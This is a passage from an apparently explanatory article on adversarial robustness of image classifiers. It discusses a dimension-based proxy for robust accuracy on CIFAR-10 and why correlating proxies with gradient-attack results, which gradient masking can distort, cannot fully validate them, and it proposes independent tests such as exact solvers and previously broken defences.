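For CIFAR-10, this dimension can be at most 3,072. It was about 3,060 for an undefended network, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for the photographs in a class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have a lower dimension. This is evidence about why adversarial examples exist, because if nearly every direction leads to images that a network confidently calls a cat, a dog photograph is probably close to one of them.

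The dimension has several weaknesses as a substitute for an attack. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, it was 1,397 for dogs but 3,016 for frogs, almost the same as the undefended network's average. The 90% threshold may also explain part of the correlation. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary ones are often at least 95% confident, so the same threshold selects a more extreme set for a robust network. Finally, the sampling depends on useful gradients. Salvatore and colleagues left out models with gradient masking because sampling them would have taken much more computation.

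### Whether correlation can validate a proxy

A proxy is most useful where attacks fail, but correlation with attack results can't test it there. Suppose a defence masks gradients, so that attacks measure its robust accuracy as 60% when the true figure is 5%. A good proxy would give this defence a low score and weaken the correlation, while a proxy distorted by the same masking would give it a high score and strengthen the correlation. If researchers leave such models out, as Salvatore and colleagues did for practical reasons, the correlation shows only that the proxy works on models for which attacks already work.

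A proxy's correlation with robust accuracy also depends on the range of models compared. A proxy can correlate strongly across networks with robust accuracies from 0% to 70% just by separating weak models from strong ones. It may still be useless for ranking the top ten, whose accuracies differ by a few points. A correlation among existing models may also disappear once developers train for the proxy. Song and colleagues suggest training for RDI, but a network could cluster its features more tightly without becoming any harder to fool.

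High correlation is enough for some purposes. A developer with 500 versions of one network could use a fast proxy to choose 20 for a full attack, since the attack would catch most mistakes. Publishing the proxy as the final score requires better evidence, from cases where the true answer is known independently of gradient attacks:

- Small networks such as the digit classifiers of Tjeng and colleagues, for which a solver has calculated exact robust accuracy.
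- Pairs of models that give the same answers everywhere but have different internal scores. The proxy should rate both the same.
- Fragile networks with an added rounding step, whose minimal distances barely change. Their score shouldn't rise.
- Defences that looked strong when they were published and that adaptive attacks later broke. The proxy should have rated them as weak.

CLEVER in its original form fails the test with rounding, and RDI fails the one with identical answers.
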